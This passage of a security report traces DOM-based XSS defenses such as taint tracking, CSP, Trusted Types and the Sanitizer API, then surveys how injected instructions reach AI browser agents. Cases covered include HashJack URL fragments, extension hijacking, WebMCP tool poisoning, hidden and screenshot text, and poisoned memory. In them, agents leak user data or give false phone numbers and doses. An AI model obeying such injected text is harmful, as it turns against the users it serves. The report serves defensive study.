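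A page can also run code by loading it from another address. The filter allowed marked text in an external script's address, but not in the part that names the protocol or server, unless the script came from the page's own site. An attacker could influence which script a page requested from a server it already trusted, but could not make it load one from the attacker's server. The same rule applied when JavaScript changed a script's address directly. Developers who had carefully cleaned a piece of text could call a special function to remove its marks.

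The filter stopped every exploit in the researchers' collection, including those that had got past the Auditor. In *Taint Tracking for Chromium*, one of the filter's developers called this result "not very surprising", because the team had used the same code to find the vulnerabilities. If the browser lost the marks on some path through a page, it would have missed both the vulnerability there and any attack that used it. The result therefore shows only that the rule worked on flows that the browser could follow.

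The same account gives an example of a flow that the browser could not follow, in which a script might check whether marked text equals a certain word and, if so, use its own unmarked copy of the word. Cai and colleagues describe this kind of implicit influence in agents. It was a smaller problem here than for Vogt and colleagues, because the code that handled the marked text belonged to the site, and its developers had no reason to remove the marks. The attacker in this example could only choose between words that the developer had already written, but the danger was greater where a site's own decoder rebuilt arbitrary text one character at a time.

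### What the filter broke

Stock and colleagues crawled the 10,000 most popular sites with the filter on to see how it would affect normal browsing. They assumed nobody was attacking their crawler, so they counted everything the filter blocked as a false alarm. They then tried to exploit each blocked function by hand.

| Part of the browser that blocked something | Domains affected | Domains where the blocked function was exploitable |
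|---|---|---|
| JavaScript parser | 50 | 22 |
| HTML parser | 73 | 60 |
| Functions that change the page directly | 60 | 8 |
| Total | 183 | 90 |

The filter interfered with one function on each of 183 domains, or 1.8% of those visited. On 90 of them the function was vulnerable, so the interference was justified, although the visitor still lost whatever the function did. Among the other 93 domains, scripts from two advertising companies accounted for 45 of the 60 in the third row. These scripts took an address from marked text but checked it against a list of approved servers before using it. The check made the scripts safe, but the filter could not recognize it.

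The filter blocked something in 0.16% of documents, or about one in 620. This was a low rate for an experimental filter, but in a browser with hundreds of millions of users it would still have broken many pages. The crawler also did not log in or use the sites as a person would.

The rate was low partly because the researchers made an exception for JSON messages, which websites often send between windows. JSON is a text format for structured data that uses braces and colons. JavaScript has a safe function for reading it, but many developers used `eval`, which runs the text as code. The filter would have blocked these messages because all their text was marked, and braces and colons are not literals. Without the exception, the filter would have affected another 90,937 documents, about six times as many as it actually blocked.

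The researchers did not want to let all marked punctuation through, because attackers could use it too. When a message looked like JSON, the browser read it as data to confirm its structure, then removed the marks from the structure but kept them on the values. A page could still read the message with `eval`, but the filter would stop it from later running any of the values as code.

They also considered a stricter filter that would block all HTML under an attacker's control, whether or not it could run code. This would have protected visitors from attacks other than XSS, such as a link altered to lead to a fake site. In the crawl, blocking marked tag names would have affected only one of the 10,000 domains, and no site used marked text to name an attribute. But blocking marked text in attribute values would have affected 4,622 domains, or more than 46%, because websites constantly copy parts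 of their own address into links, images and advertising frames. Knowing exactly where the text came from was not enough to tell harmless uses from harmful ones, since both had the same source and destination.

### Why browsers did not adopt it

The filter slowed Chromium by an average of 7% in standard speed tests, in which few strings carried marks. When the researchers made the browser treat every string as marked, the slowdown rose to 17%. *Taint Tracking for Chromium* gives a figure of 23%, and adds that the marks could double the memory a string needs. Stock and colleagues acknowledged that their prototype might be too slow for Chrome. They expected optimization to speed it up, because they had written most of the added code in a slower part of the engine to reduce the risk of errors.

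The average slowdown also understates the delay on some sites. *Riding out DOMsday* cites earlier work in which tracking had little effect on most websites but seriously slowed a handful. Browser makers compete on speed, and users of those few sites would have noticed the delay on every visit but would rarely have known when the filter stopped an attack.

Maintenance may have been a greater obstacle. According to *Taint Tracking for Chromium*, the filter required changes to more than 15,000 lines of code. For some of them, no general rule could settle whether a marked string should count as equal to an unmarked one with the same text. The two should match when a script looks up a page element by name. They should not match when the browser looks for a string in a cache, because it might then return the unmarked copy and lose the marks. The developer had to examine each lookup separately,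 and some of Chromium's own display tests still showed small differences afterward. Browser engineers would have to make similar decisions for every new string function and every optimization.

Google, Mozilla and Apple do not appear to have explained publicly why they never adopted such a filter, so the nearest evidence comes from researchers. Kanyal and Sarangi wrote in *PanoptiChrome* (2024) that the current version of Chromium had no taint-tracking engine, mainly because one is "incredibly complex to build". A 2024 talk, *Protecting Web Applications with Project Foxhound*, also described the initial effort as extremely high.

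Some of the reasons for removing the Auditor would not have applied to a taint-tracking filter. For instance, attackers could not have tricked it into disabling a site's own security code, because that code would carry no marks. The quality of the protection was therefore probably not the main problem. The filter dealt with only one type of XSS, and it would have placed a permanent burden on the most performance-sensitive parts of the browser. Websites could fix the same vulnerabilities, using a detector to help find them.

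### What Project Foxhound does now

The most successful tool to come out of this research is a detector called Project Foxhound, a modified version of Firefox that the software company SAP maintains and publishes as open source. Bensalim and colleagues worked partly at SAP. SAP's *Project "Foxhound"* lists several later academic studies and uses in industrial security testing. The Technical University of Braunschweig provides ready-made copies, so researchers no longer have to modify a browser themselves.

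Foxhound records which ranges of characters are marked and the history of each range. In SAP's example, a script marks the text "abc", converts it to capitals and adds an unmarked "def". The record attached to "ABCdef" shows that the first three characters came from the marked source and were converted to capitals. When marked text reaches a sink, Foxhound writes a warning to the developer's console and sends the details to any program listening for them. Testers can combine Foxhound with Playwright, a browser automation tool, to scan large numbers of sites.

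*Dynamic Security Analysis of JavaScript* (Calzavara, Casarin and Focardi, 2025) tested how well such tools work on the current web. Of 18 tools from the research literature, only eight were available and could be made to run, and two of those were dropped after early trials. The researchers ran the remaining six on 6,921 popular sites. Foxhound processed 95% of the scripts without failing and caused no new errors on 97% of the sites. Pages took 1.4 times as long as in an ordinary browser. PanoptiChrome, the other modified browser, processed half of the scripts and took almost 37 times as long, partly because users must switch off some of the JavaScript engine's optimizations. The researchers judged Foxhound the only tool suitable for large studies.

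The researchers also compared how many flows each tool found from cookies or browser storage into network requests. This tests for privacy leaks rather than XSS, but it relies on the same tracking. Foxhound found 919 flows, and the next best tool found 128. Automatic checks supported 94% of Foxhound's reports, and when the researchers examined ten of the remaining reports by hand, all ten were real.

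SAP advertises the 94% as Foxhound's "coverage" and says that it outperformed 17 other tools. Both claims overstate the study's results. Most of the 17 never reached the main tests, and the 94% is the share of Foxhound's reports that appeared correct, not the share of all flows that it found. Nobody knows how many flows real websites contain in total. A 2026 comparison, described in the next section, found that two taint-tracking engines each missed flows that the other detected.

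These gaps are tolerable in research, because a confirmed vulnerability is real even if the tool missed others. Keeping Foxhound up to date takes continuous work. In February 2026 its developers rebuilt the project's entire version history to match Firefox's official code, and anyone with an older copy had to download it again or adapt it. SAP offers Foxhound as a tool for testing websites. If someone used it for everyday browsing, it would show a warning in the developer console when marked text reached a sink, but it wouldn't stop the page from running the code.

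## Did DOM-based cross-site scripting decline, and which defenses can take credit?

Detectors such as Foxhound can also help show whether the web has become safer. In April 2025, Sabino and colleagues crawled popular websites with two taint-tracking browsers and confirmed about 1.6 flaws per 1,000 pages with each. Earlier crawls had confirmed 16 to 72. Much of the difference comes from changes in how browsers handle addresses and how researchers count flaws.

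### Clicking, typing and guessing addresses

Sabino and colleagues built SWIPE to reach code that earlier crawlers missed because they did not click or type. They started from 30,000 popular domains and added up to five further pages from each, keeping only those whose addresses contained a query. This left 44,480 pages, and SWIPE's modified version of Chromium spent about three minutes on each.

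SWIPE first lists a page's event handlers, the code that runs when a visitor clicks, presses a key or resizes the window. It then triggers them as a visitor would, by scrolling to the right place and moving a simulated mouse or typing. It never calls a handler directly, because the handler might belong to an invisible button that no visitor could press. SWIPE keeps the actions that run the most code, combines them and tries again. On the vulnerable pages, it ran 2,920 handlers, compared with 291 when the browser only waited. The number of confirmed flaws rose much less, from 72 to 83.

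Some code runs only if the address contains a particular setting. To find such settings, SWIPE treats the query and the fragment as unknowns and records every comparison the page's scripts make with them. A solver then looks for values that would send a script down a different branch. For example, if a shop's script checks whether the address contains `coupon`, the solver generates an address that does.

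The researchers tested this by removing the query and fragment from addresses they knew were vulnerable. SWIPE had up to 24 hours per page and recovered 15 of the 57 flaws that depended on the missing parts. In this test and a shorter run on 13,555 pages, it also found 20 flaws that the simulated clicks had missed. Most of the setting names it discovered were specific to one site, and 95.6% of them were not in the word lists of two popular guessing tools.

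SWIPE confirmed a flaw by putting a harmless marker with special characters into the address and checking that it reached a sink unencoded. This is weaker evidence than Lekies and colleagues got by running test code, but Sabino and colleagues picked ten cases and exploited all ten by hand. Across all their methods, they found flaws on 194 pages, or 0.44%. They had deliberately chosen pages with queries, so the share for the whole web could be higher or lower. They reported the flaws to the site owners and had received one reply when they published.

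### Two engines, two lists of flaws

The researchers also ran Foxhound on the same pages. Without simulated clicks, Foxhound confirmed 68 flaws and their own Chromium browser confirmed 72. Only 57 flaws were on both lists, with 15 confirmed by Chromium alone and 11 by Foxhound alone.

They examined five flaws that Chromium missed and five that Foxhound missed. Chromium missed all five because of undertainting, which means it lost the mark on the attacker's text. Foxhound missed four for the same reason. It missed the fifth because it overtainted, marking characters that did not come from the address, so the test program put its marker in the wrong place.

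If the two engines missed flaws independently, an overlap of 57 would imply about 86 flaws in total, three more than they found between them. But both engines loaded pages passively and would have missed the same click-dependent code, so 86 is probably too low.

### Why the numbers fell

| Crawl | Pages | Confirmed flaws | Per 1,000 pages | Did the browser encode the address? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
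| 2013, Lekies and colleagues | 504,275 | 8,163 | 16.19 | Partly |
| 2017, *Riding out DOMsday* | 44,722 | 3,219 | 71.98 | Not the fragment, which carried the tests |
| 2020, Bensalim and colleagues | 390,092 | 7,199 | 18.45 | No |
| April 2025, Chromium | 44,480 | 72 | 1.62 | Yes |
| April 2025, Foxhound | 44,480 | 68 | 1.53 | Yes |

The 2013 row uses all 8,163 flaws. Counting only the 6,167 on the 5,000 selected sites would give a rate of about 12.

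Current browsers replace special characters in the query and fragment of a web address with codes, so an opening angle bracket becomes `%3C`. A script that reads the address gets the code, which cannot start an HTML tag. Klein's welcome page would display the codes as text instead of running the attacker's script. The protection disappears if the page decodes the address itself, for instance to display a name with an accent correctly. Two vulnerable scripts that Sabino and colleagues reproduce from their crawl did this. Encoding the address also doesn't protect against malicious text from other sources, such as browser storage or messages between windows.

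To measure the effect of browser encoding, the researchers switched it off in Foxhound and repeated the tests. The number of confirmed flaws rose from 68 to 347, and the number of affected domains from 58 to 250. They checked a sample by hand and found no additional flaws that an attacker could exploit in a current browser. The 279 extra flaws are still mistakes in the sites' code, but the browser's encoding makes them harmless to visitors.

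Encoding does not explain the whole decline. Without encoding, the 347 flaws amount to 7.8 per 1,000 pages, less than half the 18.45 that Bensalim and colleagues found in 2020, also without encoding. Differences in counting may explain some of the remaining gap. A site can load the same script from several addresses that differ only in their query string, and if each address counts separately, the 347 flaws become 612, or 13.76 per 1,000 pages. The 2013 paper did not define precisely which flaws count as duplicates, and the later studies adopted its method. Depending on the count, unsafe code became 25% to 58% less common from 2020 to 2025, but this range does not account for differences in which sites each study visited.

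The very high rate for 2017 comes largely from ten domains, which accounted for 84% of the flaws. Advertising also contributed, since 82% of that year's flaws were in advertising or analytics pages. Advertisements fell from 44% of the frames the browser loaded in 2017 to 26% in 2025, after Chromium began blocking intrusive ones. Browsers now also refuse to load some unencrypted content into encrypted pages. In the 2025 crawl, this rule blocked 8,967 files on 931 pages, though nobody knows how many of them were vulnerable.

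Sabino and colleagues also retested 849 flaws that *Riding out DOMsday* had confirmed in 2018 and could reproduce only 25. Of the rest, 104 were on pages that no longer existed, and 448 were on pages that no longer loaded the vulnerable script. The researchers examined ten of the remaining 272 and found that the scripts had changed. Old flaws evidently disappear as sites replace their code, but retesting them doesn't reveal how many new flaws the replacements introduced.

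### What a Content Security Policy can and cannot stop

Encoding protects visitors without any work by the site, but several other defenses require the site to send the browser a rule. The oldest is the Content Security Policy (CSP), which the server sends with the page. It can list the servers from which the page may load scripts. It can also require each script to carry a nonce, a new random value that the server creates for each response. An attacker who inserts a script does not know the nonce, so the browser refuses to run the script.

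Kotowicz (2021) explains in *Trusted Types*, a report on Google's experience, that CSP is less suited to DOM-based XSS. In these attacks, the site's own approved script often passes the attacker's text to a sink, and the developer intended the script to pass text there. A policy could forbid `eval` altogether, but that would break most of the web applications tested in research that Kotowicz cites, since 70% used `eval` in their own code and 78% used it through third-party code.

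Sites also find it hard to forbid inline scripts, which are written directly into the page's HTML. According to *Web Execution Bundles* (2025), Steffens and colleagues found that 86% of sites could not forbid them because some of their JavaScript added inline code to the page while it ran. These sites have to use the `unsafe-inline` setting, which also lets the browser run inline scripts injected by an attacker.

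Adoption figures for CSP therefore overstate the protection. *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (Helme, 2026) found a policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that answered, or about 21%, and 46.8% of those policies included `unsafe-inline`. The Web Almanac's 2025 *Security* chapter puts the share with `unsafe-inline` at 92%, but it counts only policies that restrict scripts. Many sites use CSP for other purposes, such as preventing other sites from displaying their pages in a frame. Browsers ignore `unsafe-inline` in some policies that also use nonces, so a few of these sites are safer than they appear.

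### How Trusted Types works

Trusted Types, which sites switch on through CSP, deals with the sinks themselves. On the welcome page it would work as follows:

1. The server sends the page with a rule that dangerous sinks may not accept plain text. It can also list the names of the policies that scripts in the page may create.
2. A script creates a policy, a function in which the developer decides how to make text safe. Here it might encode every angle bracket and quotation mark.
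3. The script passes the greeting through the policy and gets back an object of a special type, `TrustedHTML`.
4. The script gives this object to the sink, and the browser writes the greeting into the page.
5. If any script gives the sink plain text instead, the browser raises an error and writes nothing.

With Trusted Types, the browser rejects plain text even if the developer typed it, so it doesn't need to track where text came from with marks that could be lost. Kotowicz counted about 60 sinks that can cause DOM-based XSS. Trusted Types lets a reviewer concentrate on the policies instead of checking every place where an application uses one of those sinks.

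Sites with a lot of old code can define a default policy. The browser then applies this policy to any plain text that reaches a sink. MDN's *Trusted Types API* recommends this only while developers rewrite the old code.

Chromium has supported Trusted Types since version 83, released in 2020, and Safari since version 26. Wang (2025) announced in *Intent to ship* that Firefox, the last major browser without the feature, would turn it on by default in version 148. As MDN notes, Trusted Types has worked in the latest versions of all major browsers since February 2026.

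### What Google's results show

Google has published the best evidence that Trusted Types works. By July 2021 the company had moved 130 services to it, including Google Photos and Google Contacts, and Kotowicz reported that Google had seen no DOM-based XSS in any of them. These are Google's own figures, and some of the services had moved only recently.

*If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes another of Google's defenses, in which engineers replaced dangerous browser functions with safer versions and an automatic check rejected code that still called the originals. This approach had already reduced XSS over two years. Kotowicz therefore looked at flaws that outsiders had reported after Google's code checks missed them, and estimated that Trusted Types would have prevented at least 61%. This estimate is a better measure of what Trusted Types adds, although it depends on the analysts'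 judgment of what would have happened. The remaining flaws included bugs in the sanitizers that Trusted Types policies rely on, and old code that Google had allowed to create trusted objects without a proper check.

A later account, Google's *Secure by Design*, covers hundreds of applications built on the company's standard frameworks. Together, these applications received fewer than one XSS report a year over three years. The frameworks combine Trusted Types with code checks, a strict CSP and templates that encode text automatically, so the result does not show how much each defense contributed.

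Some applications take more work than others to move to Trusted Types. A scan of Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code, which has nearly a million lines of code, found 108 places that broke the rules. According to Kotowicz, developers could easily fix 75% of them without writing a policy, usually by no longer using the sink. He also reported that many applications built with the React framework needed no changes.

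### Who uses Trusted Types

Estimates of how many sites use Trusted Types differ widely. Sabino and colleagues cite Chrome's statistics, which show that about 13.3% of pages enforced it in 2025, up from 5.8% around the time of Bensalim's crawl. Helme found it on only 318 sites in June 2026, or 0.2% of those with a CSP.

Both figures can be correct. Chromium's *Web Mitigation Metrics* explains that Chrome's counters measure shares of page loads, so a site with a billion visits counts far more than one with a thousand. Helme counted each site once and looked only at its home page. Google's services probably account for much of the gap. The Web Almanac also found that a single Trusted Types policy, with a reporting address related to Android, made up 12% of CSP headers on mobile pages. Its researchers could not explain this, but thousands of site owners are unlikely to have chosen the same address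 independently.

Trusted Types therefore protects many visits to a few large services. It cannot explain why flaws became rarer across the 30,000 domains that Sabino and colleagues crawled, and they did not measure how many of those domains used it.

### A sanitizer inside the browser

A Trusted Types policy is only as good as the function inside it, which the browser does not supply. For *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 web developers while they tried to use Trusted Types in a coding task. The researchers found major weaknesses in the feature's design and documentation, and noted that developers still have to create a proper sanitizer even when everything else works.

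The Sanitizer API builds sanitization into the browser. Developers normally insert HTML into a page with `innerHTML`, which doesn't sanitize it. They can now use `setHTML` instead, which removes dangerous parts first. In an example from Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* (2026), the browser keeps a heading but removes the image inside it, which has a script attached. Developers can change which elements `setHTML` keeps.

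The two features work well together. A site can insert all its HTML with `setHTML` and tell the browser to block the unsafe methods. The developer then often needs no policy, which avoids the risk of mistakes in a custom function.

Firefox 148 introduced the Sanitizer API in February 2026, and Chrome 146 followed in March. web.dev's *New to the web platform in February* listed Safari as not supporting it. Chrome had released an earlier version and withdrawn it, according to Chromium's *Intent to Ship*. In May, Searchlight Cyber's *Two Bypasses for Chrome’s Sanitizer API* (2026) reported two ways around the new version. A flaw in a browser's sanitizer affects every site that relies on it, but one browser update can fix it for all of them.

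### Where the rules fail

A site that enables Trusted Types gains almost no protection if its policies return text unchanged, because the browser checks only that the text went through a policy. A careless default policy is especially risky because it approves plain text from every part of the application, including unreviewed code.

Attackers can also use code that the site has already approved. AngularJS, an older framework, interprets some of the text in a page as instructions, so text that contains no script can make it run an attacker's commands. Kotowicz wrote that Trusted Types could prevent this only by breaking the framework, and advised developers to stop using AngularJS.

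Sanitizers have a problem similar to the one early browser filters had with raw HTML. A typical sanitizer library parses the HTML, removes the dangerous parts and turns the result back into text. The browser then parses that text again when the page inserts it. Because HTML parsing depends on context, the second parse can produce a different structure from the one the library checked, and harmless text may become code. `setHTML` reduces this risk because the browser cleans the parsed structure and inserts it directly. The risk returns if the page later turns the result back into text and inserts it elsewhere with an older method.

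### The site writes the rule and the browser enforces it

CSP, Trusted Types and the Sanitizer API also divide the work between the site's developers, who know which scripts and HTML their pages need, and the browser, which controls every sink. The XSS Auditor and the taint-tracking filter of Stock and colleagues did not have the developers' information and sometimes blocked harmless scripts. With Trusted Types, developers put that information into a policy, and the browser makes sure that scripts use the policy.

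This arrangement also works on input that server filters never see. The server can send a rule with the page, and the browser applies that rule to whatever the fragment contains.

The weakness is that somebody has to write the rule and keep it up to date. Mozilla says that CSP never protected most smaller sites because it required major changes and continuous review by experts. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web*, which draws on Helme's data, found that protections spread when hosting companies and other providers switched them on by default, and stalled when each site had to configure them. Report URI sells help with this configuration, but its data support the finding. Some settings also stay in place after they stop being useful. In June 2026, 163,114 sites still sent instructions for the XSS filters that browsers had removed years earlier.

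Google's security team maintains the rules for the whole company. Google says that developers who use its standard frameworks do not need to know the protections exist. Smaller sites could get the same benefit if their frameworks and hosting companies turned on strict rules by default.

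## Which inputs reach an AI agent without passing a network or server filter?

Trusted Types and automatic encoding protect a web page from malicious text in its own address, but they do not protect an AI assistant in the browser that reads the address directly. *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025) showed that three browser assistants received the whole address, including the fragment (the part after "#"), and could follow instructions hidden in the fragment. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, which sells network security.

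### Instructions after the # sign

The attack starts with a link to a genuine site, such as the victim's bank, with the attacker's instructions added after the # sign. The bank's server returns its normal page. Nothing happens until the victim asks the browser's assistant a question. The browser then gives the model the address along with the question, and the model may follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need to break into the bank's site or find a flaw in it.

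Simonovich tried six kinds of harm in Perplexity's browser Comet, Microsoft's Copilot for Edge and Google's Gemini for Chrome. Five involved misleading the user, for instance with a fake support number, a false report about a stock or a wrong medicine dose, and all five worked at least partly in all three assistants. Edge asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned the link into a Google search, so fewer people would have reached the attacker's site.

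The sixth, data theft, worked only in Comet, which could act without being told to at each step. When the user of a demonstration banking site asked about a loan, Comet sent details about the user to the attacker's server in the background. Simonovich recorded whether each attack worked but gave no success rates.

The same prompts failed in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's browser Atlas. In Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants*, Simonovich explained that Claude for Chrome had no direct access to the fragment, but he did not explain why the prompts failed in Atlas. He also thought widespread attacks were unlikely because the victim has to open the link and then use the assistant.

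The vendors disagreed about whether this was a security flaw. Bugcrowd, the service that handles Perplexity's bug reports, first closed the case because it could not identify a security impact. After Simonovich sent more examples, Perplexity rated the flaw critical and applied its final fix on November 18, 2025, nearly four months after his first report. Microsoft reported a fix on October 27 and said it had also dealt with similar variants. A Chromium engineer reproduced the attack within two days, but Google marked the report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)".

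According to Simonovich, Google considers the effect social engineering and does not count control over a model's output as a security vulnerability. This reasoning suits an assistant that only produces text, as Gemini for Chrome did in the tests, but it is less convincing for one that can act, because the injected text no longer has to persuade a person. Google had already previewed the ability to act by December 8, when Parker described Chrome's security plans.

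Google had not answered a request for comment when IT Brew's *hashjack demo hides malicious instructions in url* (2025) was published on December 2, and it does not seem to have announced a fix since. In August 2026, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the security company Zenity hijacked all five products, including the two assistants that had resisted HashJack, with ordinary content such as an email or a calendar invitation. Withholding the URL fragment from the model therefore blocks only one of the routes that manipulated input can take.

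### Who can read the hidden text at each stage

Simonovich wrote that network and server defenses miss URL fragments because the fragments "never leave the AI browser." This is true of the page request, but the call to the model sends the fragment to the provider's server.

| Stage | What travels | Who can read the hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of the link | The whole address, in an email, a post or another web page | The mail provider or the site that carries the link; a proxy that decrypts the traffic; the recipient |
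| Request for the page | The address without its fragment | Only software on the user's device |
| Call to the model | The whole address and the user's question | The runtime; the model provider; a proxy that decrypts the call |
| Outbound action | A request to the attacker's server, possibly with stolen data | Often nobody, because the request need not repeat the instructions |

A mail filter that examines links could notice a long passage of English in a link's fragment, the part after the # sign, although Help Net Security points out that attackers may disguise the text. The model's provider could remove the fragment or check it for instructions when the assistant calls the model. A company's proxy could also find the text, but it would have to decrypt the call and understand the format the assistant uses to send addresses.

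A firewall can still block the last stage by refusing the connection to the attacker's server, but it cannot help if the assistant displays a false phone number and the victim calls it. Cato recommends its own firewall and intrusion-prevention products to block such connections, so it has a commercial interest in the advice. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and Google reproduced it, so the central finding does not depend on Cato alone.

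The slogan could become true for an assistant that used only a model on the user's own computer, because it could read a fragment without sending it anywhere. TrendAI, another security vendor, reports in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte model on qualifying desktops, and that any encrypted website can run it without asking the user.

### Browser extensions

Extensions are add-on programs that run inside the browser, and many can change the pages a user visits. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, which used a malicious extension to take over the assistants in five products: Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

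The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that each assistant has a part in the browser that can view the screen and take actions, and a part on the company's servers that decides what to do. The browser part accepts orders from only one trusted web page, which belongs to the vendor. Extensions normally cannot give it orders, but they can change web pages, so Weizman's extension changed the trusted page and sent orders from there. It needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

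Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls this "Prompt Forcing" to distinguish it from ordinary prompt injection. An injected web page works only if the model treats a third party's text as an instruction. Here the instruction arrived through the channel the product reserves for its vendor.

In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could direct the agent. In Chrome itself, it could not direct the agent but could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. If it sent those commands straight to the browser component, as the description suggests, the model never received them and could not have refused. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, had warned that a built-in assistant might let attackers issue commands to the core of the browser.

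Weizman demonstrated these attacks, and nobody has reported them in real use. The victim must already have installed the extension. Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the one in Edge in July. The findings for the other three products come from Forever Security's own account, although all three vendors paid it a reward.

According to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*, the company LayerX found that browser extensions with no special permissions could reach the prompts of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and DeepSeek. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a July 2026 finding by Manifold Security about the Claude for Chrome extension. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but it did not check whether a click was real, so another extension could fake one and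 make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", this happened silently.

In the Manifold attack, the only prompt was one that Anthropic had written, so a filter would have found no malicious text at any stage. An extension's code crosses the network when the user installs it, and the store can review it then. The instructions it gives later start inside the browser, so they don't cross the network before they reach the agent there. If the model runs in the cloud, the provider also receives them, but they look as if they came from the user or the provider's own software.

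### Tools that a page offers to the agent

WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer tools to an agent, so the agent can, for example, call a checkout function instead of searching for the right button. The page's JavaScript registers each tool with a name, a description and a list of the inputs it needs. According to technical notes by a W3C Community Group, the tools run entirely in the browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) still listed WebMCP as an experiment in September 2026.

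The agent reads tool descriptions to choose a tool, so they are another source of untrusted text. Chrome for Developers warns about malicious instructions in tool names and descriptions, and about legitimate tools that return text written by strangers, such as user comments.

The site's owner may not have written all the tools. Most commercial pages load scripts from other companies, for instance to show ads, and those scripts can also register tools. Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, tested what happens if an attacker controls one of these scripts. They gave three models four jobs: searching a knowledge base, sending a sales report, paying for an online order and updating a graphics driver. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool, which immediately sent data from the task to the attacker.

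When the malicious script claimed a tool's name before the real tool could, the attack succeeded in every run with all three models. But the agents completed only 17% of their tasks, so a user would probably have noticed a problem. A less disruptive attack added a tool whose description presented it as a required step. It succeeded in 59% of runs on average, and the agents still completed 81% of their tasks.

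WebMCP tools can carry a label declaring that they only read data, and in some cases a false label was enough for an attack to succeed. In a supplementary test, agents never called an extra tool with a neutral description. When the "read-only" label was added, the attack succeeded in 60% of runs with GPT-5.4 and in all runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under Chrome's guidance, agents should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or this label clearly indicates otherwise. An agent that uses the label to decide when to ask for confirmation would be trusting the tool's author. Newer models may choose tools more carefully, but they have no additional information about whether the label is true.

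The malicious script crosses the network from the other company's server to the browser and never passes through the site's server. A proxy that decrypts traffic could read the script, but it would have to work out which tools the script will register when it runs. The finished list of tools first exists in the browser, and the runtime then sends it to the model provider. WebMCP therefore lets text avoid inspection on the way in, much as DOM-based XSS did.

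### Hidden text and text in pictures

Servers and proxies that decrypt traffic can inspect most injected instructions on the public web, although human visitors don't see them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports 15,387 confirmed injections on 11,722 pages, found by searching 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers. About 70% were in parts of the response that browsers do not display, such as HTML comments and HTTP headers.

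In the main web crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the injections, while visitors' comments accounted for only 2%. Many operators were trying to keep AI systems from using their content or to detect automated visitors. A filter on the site's server doesn't help when the operator wrote the instruction. A network filter could find such text, but it would need to distinguish it from the rest of the page's text.

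When an agent works from screenshots, the instruction may be part of an image, or it may form only when the browser combines several parts of the page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes an attack called WebInject that uses no written instruction. An attacker with full access to the model's workings calculates small changes to the page's colors that steer the agent toward the attacker's task when it takes a screenshot.

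The data behind the image still crosses the network when the page loads, and the screenshot crosses it on the way to a cloud model. To find the attack before the page reaches the browser, a filter would have to draw the page exactly as the browser will and then interpret the picture. Early XSS filters had a similar difficulty predicting how a browser would parse HTML.

Reading text from a picture also makes detection harder for some models. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 38,675 attacked pages, each prepared as HTML, simplified text, an outline for screen readers and a screenshot. It scored detectors out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-5.4 nano fell from 78 on its best text version to 38 on screenshots, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell only from 83 to 79. The researchers tested only four general-purpose models on screenshots,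 all small. They also moved or discarded any injection missing from any of the four versions, so the results do not cover attacks that exist only in the picture.

### Notifications, local files and project instructions

An assistant on a phone may read messages that never appear in a browser. In *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (June 2026), Fadilpašić reported that Android notifications could carry instructions to Gemini. WhatsApp encrypts messages between the sender's device and the recipient's, so neither a company's proxy nor WhatsApp's own servers can read the text during delivery. The text becomes readable on the phone, and if the assistant passes it to a cloud model, the provider can read and inspect it too.

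Local files have usually been on the machine for some time before an agent reads them. A programmer may download a project in January and ask a coding agent to work on it in June. The agent reads the README and the comments in the code. Many coding agents also look for a file in which the project's developers keep instructions for AI tools, such as how to run the tests. An injection in that file is especially hard to recognize because the rest of the file also consists of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

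A file that an agent opens from disk in June probably crossed the network in January, inside an encrypted download with thousands of others. A malware scanner would have had no reason to flag a sentence in English. When the agent opens the file, there is no download for a filter to inspect, but the runtime sends the text to the provider if the model is in the cloud. The text avoids the network entirely only if the model is local and the file came from the device itself or from something like a USB stick.

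Researchers have published less evidence about injections that agents read from local files than about those on web pages. The closest figures come from Chen and colleagues, who built 32,187 of their cases from injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Across the full collection, 8,432 injections were in the text of shared documents and 1,650 were on sites that host code. These counts show that attackers or pranksters put instructions in places from which people download files, but not how often a coding agent later reads those instructions from a disk.

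### Stored memory

Some agents save notes about the user and load them into the context of later conversations. If a page with injected instructions gets the agent to save a false note, the attack can continue after the page is gone. This resembles the persistent attacks through browser storage that Steffens and colleagues studied.

Public evidence on poisoned memory is also thin. Constantin lists it among four kinds of attack on agents that researchers published within about ten days in July 2026. In Chen and colleagues' collection, 734 injections (1.9%) aimed to make a lasting change or alter saved information, a category that may include more than memory.

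The text behind a note in an agent's memory had to arrive by one of the other routes, and a filter could have examined it then. When the agent reloads the note, nothing new arrives from outside. The note may also be in the agent's own words, so a search for the original sentence would not find it. If the provider stores the memory, the note may pass from the provider's database to its model without crossing the user's network. If the memory and the model are on the device, nobody outside the device can inspect later uses of the note. In either case, a defense would need to keep a record of where the note came from, possibly for months.

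### Where the comparison with DOM-based XSS holds

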